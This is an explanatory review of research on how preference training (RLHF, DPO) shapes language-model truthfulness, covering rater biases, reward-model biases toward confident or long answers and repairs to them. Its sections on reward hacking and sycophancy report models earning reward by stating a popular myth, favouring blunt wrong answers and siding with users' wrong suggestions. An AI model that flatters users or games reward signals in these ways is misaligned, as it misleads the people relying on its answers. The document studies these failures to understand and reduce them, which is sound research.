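# Truthfulness of language models trained on human preferences, and how interfaces signal reliability

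## How preference training works and what truthfulness means

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. To turn one into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers add a stage in which people compare candidate answers to the same question, and training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer they picked. These comparisons are called preference feedback, and the people who make them, whether paid annotators or ordinary users, are called raters. The best-known way of using the comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

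Raters often prefer the more accurate answer, but not always, and the training procedure treats both cases the same way. Researchers therefore study how preference training affects the truthfulness of what models tell people. Other work examines whether the citations, confidence percentages or coloured highlighting that products now show next to answers help people notice the wrong ones. Understanding this research requires knowing how the training works and what "truthful", "honest" and "calibrated" mean, since people in the field don't always use these words in the same sense.

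### From web text to ranked answers

The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and an optimiser adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model therefore learns from what people have written, including their mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be aware of it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for what AI systems assert, notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 would repeat the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The next-word objective doesn't include a check for truth, although developers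 could add one of a sort by filtering the text for accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on those answers by the same next-word method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard description, and covers InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper is old, but companies have published little about their human data since. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and this stage used roughly 13,000 prompts. The training answers contained facts when the contractor knew them or looked them up, and guesses otherwise.

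Next, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI instructed them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled this training data. It reversed the order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were, in the words of Ouyang and colleagues, "what we really care about".

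A ranking records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, so a pair can enter the data even when every candidate is wrong. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training.

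Whether a rater's choice should count as evidence of truth depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. A rater may stand in for the developers and guess what they would pick, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise a kind of authority as a representative of the public. To provide evidence about a fact, raters need expertise or some other way of knowing it. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group because OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers. Coyne also thinks the instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves a rater unsure whose standard to apply, which seems right.

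Companies still collect such judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

### How a false answer gets the higher score

Raters are too slow to score every answer during training, so developers train a substitute. This is the reward model: typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To fit it, developers assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

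P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap of zero into 50% and a large positive gap into nearly 100%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose a prompt asks whether Einstein was bad at mathematics as a boy. Answer A repeats the popular myth that he failed it at school. Answer B is correct: he excelled at it. Of every 100 raters, 60 prefer A. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is then

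−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d))

and its slope is σ(d) − 0.6. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The false answer gets the higher score.

That calculation uses only the raters' choices and no facts about Einstein. If 60 raters had picked B, the same calculation would have put the true answer 0.41 ahead. The result is also the same whether the 60 believed the myth or simply liked the way A read. A real reward model won't produce a gap of exactly 0.41, because it fits many thousands of pairs with shared parameters. Few raters usually see any one pair, so the "60%" also describes a tendency across many similar pairs. Raters commonly disagree in this way. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

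The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no probability, so no particular score means "false", and one answer still scores highest when every candidate is wrong. OpenAI had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the contractors' own written answers had an average score of zero.

### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

With a reward model in place, training can go on without people. The model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, none with human labels), the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is the average, over the model's own answers y, of

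r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and π₀(y) is the probability under the base policy, meaning the model as it stood before preference training. The second term is the drift penalty. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much each unit of drift costs.

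Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. Both are good reasons, but neither concerns truth. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so if the starting model often repeats the Einstein myth, the penalty discourages the policy from dropping it. When β is small, optimisation can turn even a modest gap like 0.41 into a large change in how often the model gives the false answer.

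This stage adds no new facts except those in the prompts. OpenAI also mixed in more next-word training on pretraining text to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tests, but that text is the same kind of material the model had already been trained on.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the base policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

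π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. The rescaling factor Z is very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for A and B, and it cancels as soon as one takes the difference that Bradley–Terry needs. What remains is a loss that involves only the model and its starting point:

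−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the recorded pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and updates are larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss no longer includes an explicit drift penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint is implicit in the comparison with π₀.

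DPO is simpler to run but changes little for truthfulness, because it uses the same choices as data and assumes the same formula for how raters choose. In the Einstein case, the loss is lowest when the difference inside the brackets is 0.41 in favour of the myth.

### Rewards that do check the answer

This process includes a truth check only if someone adds one. A rater may look things up before choosing. A developer may also add a different kind of reward, as large companies do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on several signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Current chat models are therefore shaped by more than rater preference. Their behaviour depends on the relative weights of these signals, which outsiders rarely learn.

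The clearest contrast is with tasks where a computer can check the answer. For a programming task, developers can run the model's code against unit tests, small programs that compare the code's output with the expected output. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, they can compare the final result. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes early systems that drew rewards from code execution and unit tests. Lambert describes an intermediate method, in which developers build preference pairs automatically by marking a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. This method uses the same training formula as above, but the preference is based on correctness.

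With an answer key for the Einstein question, the true answer would earn 1 and the myth 0, and the 60% would not affect the reward. Rewards based on tests or answer keys can still be wrong, because a program can pass every test its author wrote and fail on another input, and a key can contain errors. The larger limit is that many requests, such as those for advice or a short biography, have no answer key. In the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, nearly half asked for open-ended writing, and question answering of all kinds made up about 15%.

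### Truthful, honest, calibrated, precise

A longer answer about the same man might read, "Einstein grew up in Munich, failed mathematics at school, received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, and died in Princeton in 1955. I am certain of all of this."

Under the strict definition in *Truthful AI*, a system is truthful only if everything it states is true, so a single false claim makes it untruthful. In practice, the paper accepts a weaker standard, under which systems rarely state falsehoods and above all avoid those they could have been expected to recognise.

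Honesty is a match between what a system states and what it believes, so the wording of the Einstein answer doesn't show whether it is honest. The answer is honest but mistaken if the model gives the same story about mathematics whenever the question comes up neutrally, and dishonest if the model normally gets this right but repeated the myth because the user seemed fond of it. Honesty doesn't guarantee truthfulness, but an honest system whose beliefs are all true is also truthful. *Truthful AI* warns that if training rewards both honesty and some false statement, a system can satisfy it by coming to believe the falsehood.

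It is hard to find out what a model believes. Ouyang and colleagues called their model "a big black box" and measured truthfulness instead. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently to neutral questions. They then put the same fact into a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a press statement, and compare the answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Consistent answers may not amount to belief, and the models are from early 2025 or before. Still, the opposite correlations show that the accuracy and honesty scores can't be measuring the same thing.

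Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. About 80% of the claims a model marks as 80% sure should be correct. Testing this takes a set of claims, so one answer can't prove a model miscalibrated, but a model that regularly attaches "I am certain" to answers like the one about Einstein is overconfident. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor but made up facts slightly more often, and that in a surprising number of cases it confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

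Factual precision is the share of an answer's checkable claims that evidence supports. The Einstein answer makes five such claims (Munich, mathematics, the prize, Princeton, 1955), and evidence supports four, so it scores 80%. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this a standard measurement in *FActScore* by splitting model-written biographies into single facts and checking each against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies at the time averaged about 35 facts, 58% of which were supported. Checking cost about $4 per biography, which helps explain why ordinary preference labelling doesn't include it.

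The score is relative to the chosen source and gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers it as much as an invented crime. It also leaves out whatever the model declined to answer. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by refusing more often or by saying less. For example, shortening the Einstein answer to just the Nobel Prize would raise its factual precision from 80% to 100%.

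## What raters reward when they cannot check the facts

Raters often have to compare two fluent answers quickly, on a subject they know little about. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of answers. Median pay across their experiments was more than £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair. In that time a rater can tell whether an answer is readable and on topic, but can't look up 35 facts in a biography. Because the fee per pair is fixed, stopping to check also lowers a rater's hourly pay.

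Raters who cannot check the facts have to judge accuracy partly from cues in the text. Researchers have measured how much several of these cues influence ratings, including how sure an answer sounds, whether it agrees with the user and whether it cites anything.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues first measured how much factual errors lower a text's score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, or refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression predicting the overall score from the errors, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

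That result could mean that the scorers did not mind factual errors much, or that they did not notice them. An attention check in the same experiment points toward the second explanation. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and crowdworkers marked these as less factual, even though such answers can still be accurate and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression of an answer and let it influence their judgement of each separate quality.

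Their second experiment tested the effect of confident wording directly. They gave the models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers again marked errors in the texts, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 of the examples for each type of error. Excluding refusals, the share of texts with a factual error was as follows:

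| Instruction to the model | Error found by crowdworkers | Error found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The cautious texts probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and assertive prose is easy to recognise, so their counts aren't fully independent. But they counted eleven times as many errors in the assertive texts as the crowdworkers did, and bias seems unlikely to explain a difference that large.

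Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may sound more assertive.

### Agreement with the user

A rater may also favour the answer that agrees with whoever wrote the prompt. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's stated or implied belief even if the belief is wrong, and many of them trace this behaviour to raters' choices. The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. These included which answer was more truthful, which was more assertive and which better matched the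 user's beliefs. Each feature φ took the value +1, −1 or 0, and the researchers fitted a weight α for each one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The formula correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of the pairs it hadn't been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right for about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what is predictable about these raters' choices.

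No single feature had a large effect. The strongest ones raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%, a weight of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness, as GPT-4 judged it, also made an answer more likely to be preferred. In a separate test, people usually, but not reliably, preferred an answer that corrected a user's misconception to a well-written one that confirmed it.

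However, the 23 features in this analysis don't distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using an automated grader that first classifies the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then scores how much each answer supports it. The grader agreed with human labels on about 92% of test items.

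Raters favored more agreeable answers in three sets of human choices, but by different margins. In the hh-rlhf dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four answers. Excluding ties, raters in the first two sets picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to what Sharma and colleagues estimated.

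Much of this preference for agreeable answers was reasonable. When the user had made a valid factual claim, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. For contested factual claims, the gap was 9.8 points in hh-rlhf and 7.8 in Chatbot Arena. The three datasets differed most on invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and hh-rlhf raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions and may dislike being told they were in the wrong, whereas Community Alignment annotators were hired to compare values across countries and have less at stake.

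The common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery is too simple. Even reasonable choices can cause trouble in training, because the recorded pair has no label for whether the user was right. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model may learn from cases in which agreement was correct that agreement is rewarded in general.

### Citations

An answer with links looks easier to verify, whether or not anyone follows them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how links affect votes on models that search the web. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to their site asked their own questions, saw two anonymous answers to each, and cast about 12,000 votes. Most questions asked for something broader than a single fact, such as a recommendation or an analysis.

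To see which features voters rewarded, the researchers added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each term is the difference between the two answers on one feature, put on a common scale and multiplied by a fitted coefficient. A coefficient of 0.29 means one extra unit on that scale raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to σ(0.29), or about 57%.

For roughly 800 conversations they also checked the citations. An automated pipeline split each answer into claims, fetched the page cited for each one, and classified it as supporting the claim, irrelevant or contradictory. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters rewarded the two almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations had some connection to the claim. The page might be on a related subject or say something slightly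 different, and a voter would have to open it and read it closely to notice the mismatch.

Researchers who vote on answers in their own field seem to behave differently. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 such researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour before they compared answers to questions about the scientific literature. The analysis followed Search Arena's general method but put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category.

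| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | (included above) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In SciArena, a citation that didn't support its claim lowered raters' preference for an answer about as much as a supporting citation raised it. The number of citations alone had little effect.

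Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons with more controls, including one for how much unique content each answer had. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. For a typical difference between two answers (one standard deviation), greater diversity raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a higher count lowered it by 3.5. This fits with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for citation count if answers with more citations usually draw on more sources, because the count mostly measures repetition once diversity is controlled for.

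Hou and colleagues found the same pattern, with larger effects, in a second dataset, ResearchQA, where annotators with PhD-level training compared answers from two models. Diversity added 11.7 points, a higher count subtracted 6.5, and mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list subtracted 10.1. Annotators can spot a missing reference without opening any source, so this last result shows that they noticed sloppy referencing but is weak evidence of whether they checked the claims. The dataset is also small, with 169 comparisons.

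Raters' expertise could explain the difference between Search Arena and the scientific datasets, but so could other differences between the sites. A chemist may know that a cited paper is about something else without reading it. The judges in both scientific datasets also had access to the cited sources, and people who read papers for a living are more used to checking them. But in SciArena, both models also received the same retrieved passages, and the site removed bold type and bullet points, which left voters with fewer distractions. In Search Arena, each model did its own searching, so answers with many citations, relevant or not, may have been better because the model had searched more thoroughly. All three analyses are correlational, and none can separate these explanations.

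### Ratings that don't hold still

All of this assumes that raters have a preference to record, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that sometimes they don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behavior in two datasets of human ratings. On three occasions, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the model offers to help.

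In the second dataset, raters scored how harmful requests were. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request reworded. Inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores, so their errors didn't cancel out. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the average harm score rose by 13.2 points and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests.

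That figure concerns harm ratings and shouldn't be applied to judgments of fact. People can reasonably weigh harms differently, and the reversal of a majority verdict doesn't show which verdict was right. A rater who changes their mind about whether Einstein failed mathematics is unsure about a question that has a correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. SciArena provides some support for this, since experts who judged the same pairs again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

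Instability would do less damage if it were random, since random errors shrink when a developer averages over many raters. A lean that many raters share doesn't shrink. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the arithmetic for one possible cause, psychological strain. Suppose strain affects a fraction f of all judgements and changes the probability of preferring answer A by δ. The average probability is then

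p̄ = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without strain. If strain affects a fifth of judgements and shifts each by 15 points, the average moves by 3 points, whether the developer employs a hundred raters or a hundred thousand. Shared working conditions make the problem harder to see. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry only as much information as about 48 independent raters. That makes any estimate of the shift less certain, but leaves the shift itself at 3 points.

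These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters yet. They suspect that long exposure to distressing material leads raters to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. However, the evidence that such exposure strains people comes mainly from content moderators, and testing the idea directly would require records that only the companies hold. As a first step that outsiders could take, they propose an audit comparing how models respond to distressed users and to neutral questions. If they are right, the change should appear mostly in responses to distressed users, whereas a general drift toward warmth should appear in both.

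The formula is useful even if the hypothesis about strain is wrong, because it applies to any cue that biases raters in the same direction. If most raters trust assertive prose, hiring more of them makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### Evidence or authority

How a developer should interpret a vote on a factual answer depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has. Coyne treats factual accuracy as the clearest case of raters providing evidence, since the right dose of a medicine, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. Developers should therefore ask expert raters to judge from what they know, and treat agreement among them as a sign that they are right. A representative sample of the public would have no special standing on the question.

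Agreement among raters is a good sign only under certain conditions, which Condorcet's jury theorem makes precise. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With a 40% chance each, as in the Einstein case, that falls to about 2%. Raters who rely on the same misleading cue aren't independent, and each can easily be wrong more often than right.

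The argument for authority begins with the question developers ask raters, "Which answer do you prefer?", which isn't about truth. Coyne accepts that a person who answers it may be exercising a right to decide and needn't be offering evidence. Miroyan and colleagues take a similar view of the votes in their own study. They regard the winning answer as the one better suited to the person who asked, not necessarily the correct one, because nobody else knows what that person wanted.

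Coyne treats whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election as a question of authority, even though who won is a matter of fact. Coyne thinks that a company's decision to have its model decline to answer raises issues of democratic legitimacy, and that the public should have a say in that decision.

Both descriptions seem right about part of what a vote contains. Users know best what they wanted to know and how much detail they needed, but their judgment of whether the answer is true is only evidence, and often poor evidence. The difficulty is that a single vote records both judgments.

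Coyne proposes collecting a separate rating for each quality and choosing different raters for each. Someone would then have to decide how much each quality counts, which Coyne acknowledges but doesn't resolve. Raters may also struggle to judge the qualities separately. In the attention check by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers couldn't separate factuality from general quality even when the form had a separate box for it. Raters who know the subject well might do better.

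### What better raters can do

Much of the evidence above comes from hurried or untrained people, and one reply is that developers should employ better raters. Hosking and colleagues suggest a selected pool of trained raters with incentives to be careful. Among texts the model wrote without special instructions, they found factual errors in almost five times as many as the crowdworkers did, which gives some idea of what care can achieve.

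Telling people to check facts isn't enough to make them catch most errors. The instructions for that experiment asked crowdworkers to look for inaccuracies using Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers paid twice as much for error-checking as for overall scores, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. However, people who had just gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. Guidelines can evidently make raters give more weight to the mistakes they notice, even if they don't notice many more.

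SciArena is the best evidence that expert raters with training do better. Its experts penalised bad citations, and they agreed with a second expert from a closely related field on 82% of comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73%. When Miroyan and colleagues had experts re-judge 100 Search Arena votes, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. These figures come from different tasks, so their ranking is only suggestive. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, for the reasons Condorcet's theorem gives. SciArena's team also reviewed a sample of votes from outside volunteers and judged 9% of the 133 they could assess to be wrong.

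None of these researchers varied training, search tools or time separately, so their results can't show which of the three a developer should pay for. An hour of training is cheap, but if the benefit comes mostly from years of work in a field, it will be much harder to extend to the full range of questions people ask a chatbot.

Experts also have some of the same habits. In ResearchQA, an answer one standard deviation longer was 21.4 points more likely to win, a bigger effect than that of any citation measure. The longer answers may also have had more substance, and the same analysis found no reliable effect of length in SciArena, but reward models also learn to favor longer answers. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can be as lazy about citations as anyone else. They recommend giving raters explicit criteria for judging citations, along with tools that show the relevant passage of a source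 to make checking easier.

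## How the reward model learns rater biases and optimisation enlarges them

Any feature of an answer that helps a reward model predict raters' choices can raise the answer's score. If raters tend to pick confident answers, for example, the reward model can learn to favour confident wording. A slight bias among raters can grow both when the reward model learns it and when the language model is trained to get higher scores.

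Reward hacking usually means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The Einstein example counts as reward hacking if the score is meant to measure how good an answer is, but not if it is only meant to predict which answer raters will choose. The reward model fits its data perfectly and correctly predicts that raters will choose the myth, so a policy can earn more reward by repeating the myth without giving better answers.

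### Blunt wrong answers and hedged right ones

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. Four were recent, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, a small language model. The researchers took questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and worded each answer either bluntly or with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a sound reward model should rank a blunt correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a blunt wrong answer.

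The five models scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) on one set of questions. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time.

When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was blunt, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the MMLU questions, Skywork-Llama-8B then picked it 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

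Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because a direct answer is more useful when it is right. But the penalty should shrink on questions where the reward model fails to identify the right answer, and for Skywork-Llama-8B it barely did. The model scored the blunt version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions where it had ranked the blunt answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time where it had ranked them wrongly.

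Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had earlier found the same bias with numerical confidence scores. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to benchmark answers and compared two copies of each answer, one with a score between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3. Reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the benchmark labelled the answer good or bad. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores. The models therefore probably didn't learn the bias from raters who rewarded high scores, and may have extended it from confident prose.

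They correct the reward model with a short round of extra training. For each recorded pair, this training uses both the chosen and the rejected answer, each with high and with low confidence. It raises the score for high confidence on chosen answers and for low confidence on rejected ones. Policies trained with the corrected reward model were better calibrated.

The method saves the cost of an answer key, but it treats whichever answer the raters choose as correct. In the Einstein case, 60 of every 100 raters chose the myth, so most of this training would reward stating the myth with high confidence.

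### From rewarding length to penalising it

Length was the first of these biases to attract much study. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three preference datasets and measured how much of the reward gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. On WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, training more than doubled the average answer length, and only 2% of the gain remained. The share was 27% for synthetic dialogues and 53% for technical questions, where upvotes served as preferences.

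They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model to its starting point in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. These judges may favour length themselves, so the win rates are weak evidence of either model's quality, but they do show that a reward with no information about content could produce most of the measured improvement.

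The datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the reward model had apparently relied on length for much of its predictive ability.

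Developers have since curated their data to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave the five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one correct and one wrong. The correct answer was either about as long as the wrong one or more than twice as long. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher. The last column gives the results after a repair explained below.

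| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of equal length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers. The four newer models lost between 7 and 25 points when the correct answer was long. They overcorrect for length when an answer gets wordier but its correctness stays the same. On the more varied answers in RewardBench 2, they still tended to score longer answers higher, perhaps because longer answers there are often better.

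### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

The repair in the last column changes the reward model's internal numbers without retraining it. These numbers, called activations, are what the final layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues collected the activations h for many hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations of every new answer before the final layer computed the score:

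h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove (α = 1 removes all of it). For length, the researchers used long and short versions of correct answers in the same way.

The repair cut the average accuracy penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. After that, a reward model's preference for blunt or hedged wording depended on whether it had ranked the answers correctly, so the repair had not simply trained it to favour hedging. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the blunt version of a correct answer above the hedged one in 65% of cases where it had ranked the blunt answers correctly, and in 34% of cases where it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging repair and fell to 69.3% after the length repair.

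The method works because these biases lie mostly along one direction in the models' activations. A simple classifier trained on the activations distinguished hedged from blunt answers well for all five models, and almost perfectly for two. After a single direction was removed, a new classifier did little better than chance.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added low, medium and high confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the highest-scoring label and whether the reward model got the question right. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component along those directions left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

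The researchers took questions that a reward model had got right on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction reduced this sycophancy in many cases, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On a set of reasoning tasks called BigBench, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the removal and 16.0% after it. Correct suggestions fixed 57.0% of the model's own mistakes before the removal and 16.8% after it.

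A hedge looks much the same in every answer, but whether agreement is good or bad depends on whether the user is right. A classifier meant to distinguish agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harmful agreement therefore had hardly any separate direction that could be removed.

### When correcting one bias feeds another

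Even a successful correction to a reward model can cause problems when a policy is trained on the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. The researchers trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

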